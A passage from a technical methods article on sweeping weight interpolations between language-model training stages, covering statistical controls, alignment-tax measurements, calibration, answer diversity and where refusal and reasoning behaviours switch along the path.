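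Low numerical precision can create a false threshold. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. If training moved a weight from 1 to 1.0078, a mixture stored in this format rounds the weight to one of those two values, switching at about λ = 0.5. If most of a stage's changes are this small, rounding alone could make behaviour switch near the middle of the sweep. Mixing, storing and running the models in 32-bit precision avoids the problem but doubles the memory needed.

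Hardware can also affect the results. In *SLIM*, average scores for the same mixtures differed by up to 0.34 points between two groups of graphics processors. Hardware caused a more serious problem in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, where Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small Qwen3 model with DPO and mapped which internal features were active together after 12, 29 and 60 steps. In their first analysis, the number of copies that differed more from the base model than from one another rose from 0 to 2 to 4, which looked like a clean dose-response relationship. But they had analysed the base model on a different type of processor from most of the copies. When they repeated the analysis on one type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim.

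Every mixture also needs the same version of the same grader. *SLIM* used WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as refusals or not, on two sets of harmful requests. A supplementary score included harmless requests:

S = (R_harmful + 100 − R_harmless) / 2

The two R values are refusal rates in percent. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 50, so plots of a sweep should show the two rates separately. Mixtures can also produce half-refusals and garbled text that were rare in the grader's earlier inputs. Kou and colleagues found that their automatic dialect detectors agreed with a panel of experts on 28 of 30 model replies but gave false alarms on users' own messages. Checking some answers from the middle of the sweep by hand would catch a similar weakness in a refusal grader.

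### The grid and the number of prompts

Steps of 0.1 give eleven models, including the endpoints, which is enough to find where most behaviours change. Testing this many is quick for small models. In *SLIM*, building and testing 36 mixtures of Gemma 2 9B on five benchmarks took 5.2 hours on a single H100 processor. At that rate, eleven would take about 1.6 hours.

The next step is to add values where the response moves. If the refusal rate is 12% at λ = 0.3 and 71% at λ = 0.4, testing every 0.02 between them will show whether the rise is gradual or sudden. A finer grid is of little use where the curve is flat, because the differences between neighbouring models will be smaller than the sampling error. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is

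SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 prompts and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way. Halving the error takes 2,000 prompts. The two harmful sets in *SLIM* contain 320 and 749 prompts, which give standard errors of 2.8 and 1.8 points at the same rate. Sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts makes the estimate for each prompt more precise, but it is not equivalent to using 5,000 different prompts.

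The error in a switch point is approximately the standard error divided by the slope of the curve. In the example above, refusal rises by 59 points over 0.1, so an error of 2.2 points moves the switch point by about 0.004. If refusal rose by 60 points across the entire sweep, the same error would move the switch point by about 0.04.

Neighbouring mixtures answer the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing two overall rates. Suppose that between two values of λ, b prompts change from answered to refused and c change back. The rate rises by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

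SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 25 and c is 5 out of 500, the rise is 4 points with a standard error of 1.1 points. Treating the two rates as separate samples near 50% would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and the change would look like noise. *SLIM* applies the same idea to averages of several tests with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items, using the same draw for both models, and records how much the difference varies.

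It is tempting to save effort by testing only the endpoints and the midpoint and then fitting a curve. With scores M(0), M(½) and M(1), the quadratic curve used in *SLIM* becomes

M(λ) ≈ (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ) M(0) + 4λ(1 − λ) M(½) + λ(2λ − 1) M(1)

When this method predicted the average score on five tests for untested mixtures of two fine-tuned models, it was off by an average of 1.74 points on Gemma and 1.38 on Llama. It was much less reliable for single tests. Across mixtures of all eight Gemma models, the predicted and measured rankings in mathematics were slightly negatively correlated. A quadratic also fits abrupt changes in behaviour poorly. If refusal is 0% at λ = 0 and 100% at both 0.5 and 1, the formula predicts 112.5% at λ = 0.75.

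### Repeating the training

Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one pair of checkpoints, but retraining with another random seed might give a different curve. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3 model four times with SFT, changing only the seed. By their measure of internal activity, the runs were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other and 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. The difference between two runs was therefore more than half the apparent effect of training.

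Behaviour also varies between training runs. Kou and colleagues ran DPO on OLMo 2 1B four times with 60,000 added preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect. Compared with controls, matching on features absent from those pairs rose by 0.090 in the first run and by 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 in the others. An estimate from the first run alone would have been roughly three times the typical effect.

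A tester with enough compute should therefore retrain the later stage from the same earlier checkpoint with several seeds and run a sweep for each. Chen and colleagues prove that even if all k runs differ more from the starting model than from one another, the p-value for the null hypothesis that the stage changes the model no more than a change of seed does cannot be lower than 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With four runs the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes nineteen runs.

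Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. If n₁ runs of one method and n₂ of another end up in ranges that don't overlap, the corresponding bound is

p ≤ 2 n₁! n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

With four runs of each, that is about 0.029. Sweeps of public checkpoints usually have one run per stage, so their results apply to those checkpoints and only tentatively to the method that produced them.

### Sweeping part of the model

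To locate a behaviour in the model, a tester can vary λ for one layer or one type of module and hold the other weights fixed. Holding them at the earlier stage tests whether the update to that layer or module type is enough to produce the behaviour. Holding them at the later stage tests whether the behaviour persists when that layer or module type returns to its earlier weights.

The two versions can disagree because the parts interact. In the toy model from the first section, the output is the product of two weights, which training changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1). Updating only the first weight raises the output from 3 to 9. Starting from the trained model and restoring only the first weight lowers the output from 3 to 1. The same update therefore seems to contribute 6 when it is applied alone and 2 when it alone is undone, though training as a whole leaves the output unchanged.

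Sweeping each layer of a 32-layer model over a full 11-point grid would require 352 mixtures. Starting with blocks of eight layers requires fewer, as does sweeping all the attention modules, which move information between tokens, and then all the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately. Interpreting the result also requires the length of each part's update, since a block may have more effect only because training changed it more.

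### Placebos and other controls

The simplest control is to run the merging software at λ = 0 and λ = 1. The output weights should be identical to the original endpoints, and their scores should match under the same test settings. A mismatch reveals errors such as a dropped token row, a change of precision or a configuration copied from the wrong model. This control also prevents the common mistake of comparing processed mixtures with endpoint scores taken from a developer's model card.

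For a placebo in a random direction, the tester draws a list of random numbers r, one for each weight, and scales it to the length of the update:

θ_placebo(λ) = θ_before + λ ‖δ‖ r / ‖r‖

Matching the length within each weight matrix is best, because training may change some matrices far more than others. A stricter placebo keeps the size of each weight's change but reverses the sign of that change with probability one half. A weight that training raised from 2 to 2.1 is then equally likely to move to 2.1 or 1.9. This reflected update is exactly as long as the real one and, in a model with billions of weights, almost perpendicular to it.

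Both placebos come from the November 2026 *BUMP* study of image classifiers, the source of the small gain near an endpoint mentioned in the previous section. Kiss and colleagues used 50 pairs of independently trained networks, sixteen times the standard width, and tested them with and without matching the neurons. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Direction of the step | At λ = 0.1 | At the best λ on the test images |
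|---|---|---|
| Trained network, neurons matched | +0.181 | +0.227 |
| Trained network, neurons not matched | −0.073 | +0.056 |
| Random direction | −0.002 | +0.031 |
| Reflected coordinates | −0.077 | +0.028 |

Only the step towards a matched, trained network helped at the fixed λ, which the researchers chose using the training images. The reflected step did more harm than the random step of equal length, presumably because it makes its largest changes to the same weights as the real step. The last column shows the danger of picking λ on the test data. Because the search includes the unmixed network, its best result can never be worse than that network's, and even the placebos appear to help slightly.

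The gain also did not come from copying the other network's answers. In an average pair, about 60 of the 10,000 test images changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The second network's top choice matched 40.7 of the newly correct labels, and an unrelated third network's matched 39.3. The gains were larger for less trained networks, at 0.73 points after 60 of the 250 passes through the training data. A small interior peak in a sweep of language models may therefore mean that an endpoint had room to improve and that little specific knowledge transferred from the other stage. This is an extrapolation, because these networks were independent image classifiers, while successive language-model checkpoints are related.

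In a sweep for refusal, placebos (random changes to the weights) should start from both the earlier and the later model. Those from the earlier model test whether disturbing the weights makes it refuse. Those from the later model test whether a disturbance removes refusals, since random noise alone may weaken safety training. Several random draws are better than one, and each should use the same prompts and grader as the real sweep.

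### What a report of a sweep should state

- The exact name and revision of both endpoints, and every training stage between them
- The formula for the path, which endpoint is λ = 0, and any deletion rate or random seed
- The length of the update vector relative to the weights, overall and for each type of module
- The full text of the prompt format, including any system prompt, and the treatment of the tokenizer and added tokens
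- The decoding settings and maximum answer length
- The numerical precision used for mixing, storing and running the models, and the type of processor
- The grader and its version, with its error rate on answers from the middle of the sweep
- All values of λ tested, and which ones the tester added after seeing the first results
- The number of prompts, the uncertainty at each λ, and whether comparisons between mixtures were paired
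- The share of garbled or unfinished answers at each λ
- The number of training runs behind each endpoint
- Scores for both endpoints before and after they passed through the merging software
- Results for the placebos at the same distances, and the number of random draws

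## Reading capability loss from the curve

The mixtures between two endpoints can show that a small alignment tax is the net result of a larger loss and a gain, or that most of the loss comes late, after the model has acquired much of what the training was for. Published sweeps contain examples of both.

### The founding study

In a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations with ChatGPT to make the model at λ = 0. They then trained that model with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to make the model at λ = 1. Most of their experiments used rejection sampling, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers.

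As training went on, the reward rose while scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Question answering scores improved at first and then declined, so a short training run would have shown a gain on that task instead of a loss.

Lin and colleagues plotted these abilities against reward. Each mixture is a point, and the points form a trade-off curve. One method beats another if its curve shows more ability at the same reward. They also drew curves for several other ways to limit forgetting: stopping RLHF early, penalising distance from the starting weights, LoRA, training the model to imitate its earlier outputs, and averaging weights during training. All of these reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Mixing the two finished models gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them across a range of settings.

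At the same reward, an interpolated model tends to keep more of the older abilities than a checkpoint from partway through RLHF. The loss measured at a point on the sweep therefore probably understates what the model had lost when it reached that reward in training.

Two other methods also did worse than mixing overall. The first was the usual reinforcement learning penalty on answers that are unlikely under the starting model. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but mixing reduced it more at the same reward. The second was replay, which adds pretraining text to the RLHF data. Replay did better than mixing on reading comprehension but worse on question answering and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining, so it may have given the model little practice at some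 abilities.

Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2 for general use and report that it reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that mixture contains only a fifth of the RLHF update. It would be surprising if so little of the update kept the full reward, so anyone reusing the value should check which endpoint it refers to.

### Overlapping features

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit with a theory about features, the clues a model uses to choose an answer. Suppose two models each judge whether a film review is positive by a majority vote of three independent clues, and each clue is right 75% of the time. Each model is then right 84.4% of the time. If the two models use different clues, their average can draw on all six and is right 89.6% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If both models use the same three clues, accuracy stays at 84.4%.

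The tasks also have to be related. If one model judges reviews and the other picks translations of French words, the clues of one say nothing about the labels of the other, and averaging improves neither. For related tasks, the theory gives the gain in accuracy as

gain = F(√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p) √n)

Here n is the number of features each model uses, n₀ is the number they share, and p is the probability that a feature fails and points to a random label. F is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. In the film example, each clue is right 75% of the time, so p is 0.5, because a clue that fails still points to the correct one of the two labels half the time. The strength of the evidence rises from 0.87 to 1.22 if the models share no clues, and doesn't rise if they share all of them (n₀ = n).

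The theory covers an equal mixture of two one-layer classifiers, so Lin and colleagues apply it to a 26-layer language model only by analogy. Early layers do basic work, such as representing word meanings, that both translation and helpful answers need, so averaging those layers should help with both.

To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's layers into an input, a middle and an output block, then mixed one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Mixing the input block improved both the reward and the older abilities, and the result held for DPO and another reinforcement learning method, PPO. Part of the alignment tax therefore seems to have brought no gain in reward, since undoing some of the change to the input block improved both.

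The researchers then gave each of the three blocks its own λ, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging. They kept the mean of the three values fixed and chose values that made the mixture assign high probability to about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model. This improved the trade-off further. At the same mean λ, dividing the model into six or nine blocks raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because of overfitting. In a separate test, they tuned 26 values, one per layer, for reading comprehension alone, and the resulting models did poorly on common-sense questions.

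On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO model from 2023, heterogeneous averaging raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. On a Gemma-based version of Zephyr, it raised the win rate from 11.3% to 11.5%. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has only 805 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 1 point and neither win-rate gain is conclusive.

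### Mixing during training

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, argued that a single mixture made after training can only trade one ability for another. They trained models with DPO and compared a one-off linear mixture of the SFT and DPO models with a method that mixes at every training step. The benchmark column averages tests of mathematics, coding, reading, knowledge and other skills, while GPT-4 graded the other two tests for answer quality:

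| Model | Benchmarks | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| After DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| One-off mixture | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
| Mixing at every step | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| After DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| One-off mixture | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| Mixing at every step | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

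DPO slightly raised the benchmark average of both models, so mixing had no overall loss to recover, only losses in particular skills. For example, Qwen's coding score fell from 23.0 to 22.1, and the one-off mixture scored 24.0. But the Qwen mixture scored below both endpoints on the two quality tests, and the Llama mixture did so on the benchmarks. Each model had only one mixture, so other values of λ might have done better.

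Mixing at every step replaces the ordinary training update Δ with

(1 − w) M(Δ) + w M(τ)

where τ is the SFT model's weights minus the base model's, M keeps a random fraction of the entries, and w is a small weight. Each step thus also moves the model slightly further in the direction that SFT took. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, the benchmark average was highest at w = 5 × 10⁻⁷, and much larger values made training unstable. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing only every K steps, with K between 5 and 200. As K grew, MT-Bench scores fell considerably and the benchmark average fell less.

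This method changes what the model learns, so the result need not lie on the line between the original endpoints. It can reduce an alignment tax, but it doesn't measure how much capability the original training removed. The same is true of more recent work such as *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which projects the gradients of safety training to preserve general abilities.

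### Accuracy and calibration from base to instruct

The most detailed published sweeps are by Hu and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026). They cover all of post-training, from base to instruct model, for Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The tests include MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), the hardest problems in MATH (competition mathematics), and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length.

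Between base and instruct model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose in four of the eight pairs and fell in the other four. Calibration got worse in all eight. ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. On GPQA, the average confidence of the larger Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% with instruction tuning, while accuracy barely changed. The 12-billion-parameter instruct model was right 33.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.60.

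These are selected rows from the straight-line sweep of that model:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 34.65 |
| 0.2 | 43.97 | 0.126 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 35.82 |
| 0.4 | 44.17 | 0.221 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 35.32 |
| 0.6 | 43.82 | 0.312 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 34.82 |
| 0.7 | 43.24 | 0.353 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 34.56 |
| 0.8 | 42.15 | 0.395 | 67.7 | 51.9 | 34.06 |
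| 0.9 | 41.36 | 0.431 | 75.1 | 55.9 | 32.80 |
| 1 | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 33.64 |

Measured from the endpoints alone, the tax on MMLU-Pro is 2.5 points. (The 2.6 in the first section comes from rounded scores.) Between the endpoints, the score rises by 1.8 points up to λ = 0.4 and then falls by 4.4. It drops below the base model's score at about λ = 0.78, so mixtures up to that point have no tax on this test. At λ = 0.7, the mixture has 82% of the gain in mathematics and 62% of the gain in instruction following.

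Calibration behaves differently. ECE rises by 0.04 to 0.05 with almost every step of 0.1, so even a small share of the update makes the model more overconfident. At λ = 0.4, it has risen by 39% of the total, about the same proportion as the 38% for IFEval. (The larger rise after λ = 0.9 may partly be an artefact.)

Hu and colleagues call mixtures near the accuracy peak a "sweet spot" because they are more accurate and better calibrated than the instruct model. That holds for MMLU-Pro, but at λ = 0.4 the model follows only 41% of the IFEval instructions, compared with 77% for the instruct model, and mixing also brought back some toxic output. That mixture would therefore be a poor assistant, although the peak is useful for diagnosis. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses this kind of mixing as a benchmark for a method that improves calibration during training.

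The choice of path made little difference to this model's MMLU-Pro scores. The straight line and SLERP were within 0.2 points of each other at every λ. DARE-TIES scored up to 0.9 points lower than the straight line from λ = 0.3 onwards, as one might expect from the random noise it adds. The straight line and SLERP differed more on IFEval for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on the straight line were 43, 27, 50 and 33 at λ = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while on SLERP they rose smoothly from 41 to 53. The two paths differed by less than 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, so the weights were probably almost the same. The drops on the straight line therefore seem more likely to come from a fault in the generation settings or in handling the end of an answer than from a real loss of ability.

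### Model size

Hu and colleagues report that mixing becomes more effective with size. They mostly measure the gain over the instruct model, which includes any tax that the mixture simply avoids. The gain over the better endpoint is a stricter measure of an interior peak. These are the MMLU-Pro scores from the SLERP sweeps:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | λ | Gain over better endpoint |
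|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.94 | 29.80 | 30.56 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.35 | 39.82 | 44.25 | 0.4 | 1.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.39 | 47.80 | 51.91 | 0.5 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.73 | 28.08 | 29.35 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.12 | 32.77 | 37.82 | 0.9 | 5.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.55 | 43.07 | 45.82 | 0.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.72 | 37.72 | 37.72 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The gain grows with size in the Gemma models, but in the Qwen models it is largest at 3B. The best λ also differs between families, so the default of 0.5 that Hu and colleagues suggest would miss much of the gain for the 3B Qwen model, which scores 36.35 at that setting. The Llama model has no interior peak on this test, and neither does the 12B Gemma model on BBH, where the instruct model's score of 63.27 is slightly higher than that of every mixture.

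### Gains and sampling error

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a score near 44% has a standard error of 0.45 points. In the 12B straight-line sweep, the peak is 1.8 points above the base score, nearly three times the standard error of the difference when treating the scores as independent samples. A paired comparison would probably be more precise. Picking the best of nine mixtures somewhat exaggerates the peak, but all five mixtures from λ = 0.2 to 0.6 beat the base model by at least 1.4 points.

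The GPQA gains are much less certain. In the same sweep, the best mixture scores 35.82% and the base model 34.65%, a difference of only 14 answers out of 1,192. That total matches the combined size of GPQA's three question sets (546, 448 and 198), but the smaller sets are subsets of the larger ones, so only 546 questions are distinct and some count three times. The standard error of each score would be 1.4 points if all 1,192 questions were independent, but it is about 2.1 points after allowing for the repeats.

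The largest Gemma model gains 1.9 points on GPQA over its better endpoint, and Llama gains 1.5. A paired analysis might show that these gains are real, but it would need to count each distinct question only once. The best λ for GPQA is also unstable. Hu and colleagues describe it as settling around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models, but in their SLERP sweeps it is 0.2 at 12B and 0.7 at 27B. GPQA's ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.60 at 12B, an increase far too large to be sampling error.

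### Variety of answers

A model can become more accurate while giving less varied answers. For problems with checkable solutions, a common measure is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Suppose an early checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its Pass@1 is 50%, and its Pass@4 is 94%. A later checkpoint always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its Pass@1 and Pass@4 are both 60%. A test with one attempt per problem would show the 10-point gain in Pass@1 but not the 34-point drop in Pass@4.

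*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) found this pattern during SFT on mathematics. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten passes through the data and sampled 100 solutions per test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The Gemma model increasingly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem, with less variety in its final answers, arithmetic steps and wording.

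The researchers then mixed the weights of an early checkpoint, saved after one pass, with those of later ones. Some mixtures had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. An equal mixture generally worked well. On a set of 500 competition problems, the equal mixture from Gemma scored 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several attempts. Both endpoints came from SFT, so this sweep measures a capability loss from prolonged fine-tuning, not from preference or safety training.

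Dang and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the average Pass@k over all test problems:

average Pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error)² + Var(ρ)]^(k/2)

The average error is the mean of 1 − ρ, and Var(ρ) is the variance of the success rate across problems. For k of 2 or more, an increase in either lowers the bound. In the ten-problem example, the later checkpoint has a lower average error, but its variance has risen from 0 to 0.24. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, reduced the variance but increased the average error. Mixing reduced both, and the unmixed checkpoints did not reach the final mixture's Pass@k at any temperature.

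The effect was milder in a larger model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general reasoning data and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Pass@k rose more slowly with longer training rather than falling, and mixing still improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k.

Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit on open-ended tasks, where some mixtures of Gemma 3 12B combined useful answers with a wide range of distinct ideas. On SimBench, where the model predicts how groups of people answer questions, the base model scored 7.7, the instruct model 18.2 and the best mixture 20.4. Because the instruct model outscored the base model, comparing only those two would suggest no alignment tax.

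How much variety alignment removes depends on the model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them into clusters. The answers formed an average of 9.3 clusters per question for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 3.6 for its instruct version. Instruct versions of a Llama and a Mistral model averaged 7.3 and 7.9. The paper attributes all three reductions to alignment, but it compares the Llama and Mistral models with Qwen's base model instead of their own, so only the Qwen comparison isolates the effect of post-training.

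### What the shape suggests about the tax

A score that falls in a straight line suggests that the loss grows with the update and that no mixture avoids it. Calibration in the 12B Gemma sweep comes close to this pattern. But average accuracy can also fall in a straight line when each answer changes abruptly, if the questions flip from right to wrong at different, evenly spread values of λ. Plotting the λ at which each question flips would show whether this is happening.

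An interior peak suggests that the update helps and harms the same test. The simple geometry from the second section, in which benefits level off and damage accelerates, gives a rough way to separate the two. If A is the full benefit and B the full damage, the change in score is

A[1 − (1 − λ)²] − Bλ²

For the 12B model's MMLU-Pro scores, A = 4.6 and B = 7.2 give the observed peak and the observed net loss of 2.5 points. The curve is within 0.25 points of the measured score at every λ. On this reading, post-training did almost three times as much damage as the endpoint scores suggest, but most of it was offset by a gain, perhaps from learning the format of exam questions.

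The formula is a parabola, and any smooth curve with one peak looks roughly like a parabola, so the good fit doesn't prove that these two effects exist. The gain could instead come from mixing itself, as in the film-review example, where the average of two models uses more clues than either. The values of A and B also depend on the assumption that damage grows as λ².

A late drop suggests a more favourable trade-off, since most of the update can be applied before the test score falls. The ability may still weaken before the score does. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 4 points in the model's raw scores before training and trails it by 1 afterwards. If the scores change linearly with λ, the lead is 4 − 5λ. The model answers correctly until λ = 0.8, though the lead shrinks from the start. Recording the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy would show the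 decline much earlier.

### Suppression, interference or erasure

Several explanations are possible when a mixture regains an ability that the later model seems to have lost. The later model's weights may still store the knowledge, but the model may assign more probability to other answers (suppression). Changes made for another purpose may disrupt an otherwise intact computation (interference). Or training may have removed the knowledge from the weights (erasure). Recovery at a λ close to 1 is often taken as evidence for suppression or interference, because a small share of the earlier weights was enough to restore the ability.

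That evidence is weak because every mixture below λ = 1 contains some of the earlier model's weights. In the example above, suppose that training suppresses the knowledge by leaving the 4-point lead intact and adding a 5-point preference for the wrong answer. The mixture's lead is then 4 − 5λ. Now suppose that training instead erases the 4-point lead and adds a 1-point preference for the wrong answer. The mixture's lead is 4(1 − λ) − λ, which is also 4 − 5λ. The two curves are identical, so no sweep of this score can distinguish suppression from erasure.

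The layer experiments by Lin and colleagues give somewhat better evidence for interference. Moving the early layers partway back to their pre-RLHF weights improved the older abilities, even though the middle and output layers stayed as RLHF had left them, so those later layers could still support better performance when they received different input. RLHF may still have erased something in the early layers, since interpolation would have put part of it back.

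Testing the later model without mixing gives stronger evidence for suppression. If the model is overconfident, one can divide its raw scores by a constant (temperature scaling), which changes its confidence but not which answer it ranks first. If this restores calibration, the model had kept its ranking of the answers and only exaggerated the differences between them.

Dang and colleagues provide a similar test for variety. At the last SFT checkpoint of Qwen2.5 0.5B, four ordinary attempts included the right answer for 65% of problems, while the four final answers that the model gave most often included it for 81%. For many problems, the model could still produce the right answer but gave a wrong one more often. The remaining 19% could include both problems that the model lost the ability to solve during training and problems that it could never solve. Checking the early checkpoint's results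 on each of these problems would help to separate the two groups.

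## Finding where refusal and other behaviours switch on

The steepness of a refusal curve depends on the prompts as well as on the model, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

### What a steep curve means

Give each prompt a refusal margin, the amount by which the model's score for opening with a refusal exceeds its score for opening with an answer. Suppose that the margin changes in a straight line along the sweep:

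margin = a + bλ

The model refuses when the margin is positive, as it would if it always picked the likeliest opening. The starting value a differs between prompts, because a blatant request begins closer to refusal than a veiled one. Let a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the update push every prompt by the same amount b. The share of prompts refused is then

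R(λ) = Φ((μ + bλ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The switch point is −μ/b, where the average prompt has a margin of zero. Going from 10% to 90% refusal takes 2.56σ/b of the path.

With μ = −4 and b = 8, the switch point is 0.5. If σ = 0.5, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 0.16 of the path, from λ = 0.42 to 0.58. If σ = 2, it takes 0.64, from 0.18 to 0.82. In both cases every margin moves at the same constant rate, so nothing inside the model changes suddenly. The curve is steeper when σ = 0.5 because the prompts are more similar, and a hundred paraphrases of one request would give a nearly vertical curve.

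Prompts can also differ in how strongly the update affects them. If b has a standard deviation of 2 around its mean of 8, independently of a, the σ = 0.5 curve spans 0.40 of the path instead of 0.16. It also becomes lopsided, running from 0.36 to 0.75, though the switch point does not change.

Sampling flattens the curve too. If the model samples its opening from its usual probabilities, and refusing and answering are the only options, its chance of refusing a given prompt is 1/(1 + e^−margin). With b = 8, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over 0.55 of the path.

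A tester can look for a real jump by recording the margins. If a prompt's margin stays flat and then leaps between neighbouring mixtures, that is evidence of a jump. When only refusal rates are available, the inverse of Φ converts each rate into a distance from the threshold in units of σ. A rate of 2.3% becomes −2, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Under the simple model these values lie on a straight line with slope b/σ, so a sharp bend means some assumption has failed.

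### A switch between two styles of answering

The best-measured switch concerns explicit reasoning instead of refusal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, mixed two versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version (λ = 0) answers directly, while the Thinking version (λ = 1) writes out a long chain of reasoning, closes it with a special marker and then answers. The researchers counted the answers that contained the closing marker. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 64 attempts per problem, and the instruction-following test IFEval, with eight attempts per prompt:

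| λ | AIME answers with marker (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | IFEval score (%) | IFEval tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 2,091 |

Almost all of the change in the marker happens between λ = 0.4 and 0.6. The margin formula fits this change without assuming a phase transition, which is what Wu and colleagues call it. Fitting the formula to the AIME rates at 0.4 and 0.5 gives a switch point of 0.49 and a slope b/σ of about 24. It then predicts 99.6% at λ = 0.6, where the measured rate is 100.0%. The same calculation puts the switch point at 0.48 on both IFEval and a set of graduate-level science questions, and again predicts the rates at 0.6 to within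 half a percentage point. However, three informative mixtures per test are too few to rule out a sudden internal change.

For comparison, when Hu and colleagues interpolated Gemma 3 12B from its base to its instruct model, the IFEval score moved by only 1.6 units of σ over the entire path. It passed 50% near λ = 0.6, but so gradually that the switch point is not very informative about the model. IFEval's instructions range from trivial to awkward, whereas ending the reasoning with a marker is a single habit that applies to every prompt.

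The IFEval score in Wu and colleagues' sweep falls by almost 15 points and then recovers, although both endpoints score above 83%. They attribute the fall to longer answers, since some of the instructions limit length. One of their examples suggests a more specific cause. The prompt requires one of three fixed phrases. The mixture at λ = 0.4 first writes a paragraph of reasoning, much as the Thinking model does, but ends it with a tool-call marker instead of the closing marker. A grader that uses the closing marker to remove the reasoning would treat the whole paragraph as the answer and mark it wrong.

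The reasoning seems to switch on before the marker does. At λ = 0.2, answers to IFEval are already four times as long as the Instruct model's, but none contains the marker. The dip looks more like a formatting failure than a lost ability, because at λ = 0.5 at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 93.0% of the prompts, compared with 89.5% for the Instruct model.

The endpoints used their own sampling settings, while all the mixtures used the Thinking model's, which breaks the rule of changing only the weights. This difference can't explain the dip, because the IFEval score moved by at most 1.6 points when Wu and colleagues varied the settings at λ = 0.4.

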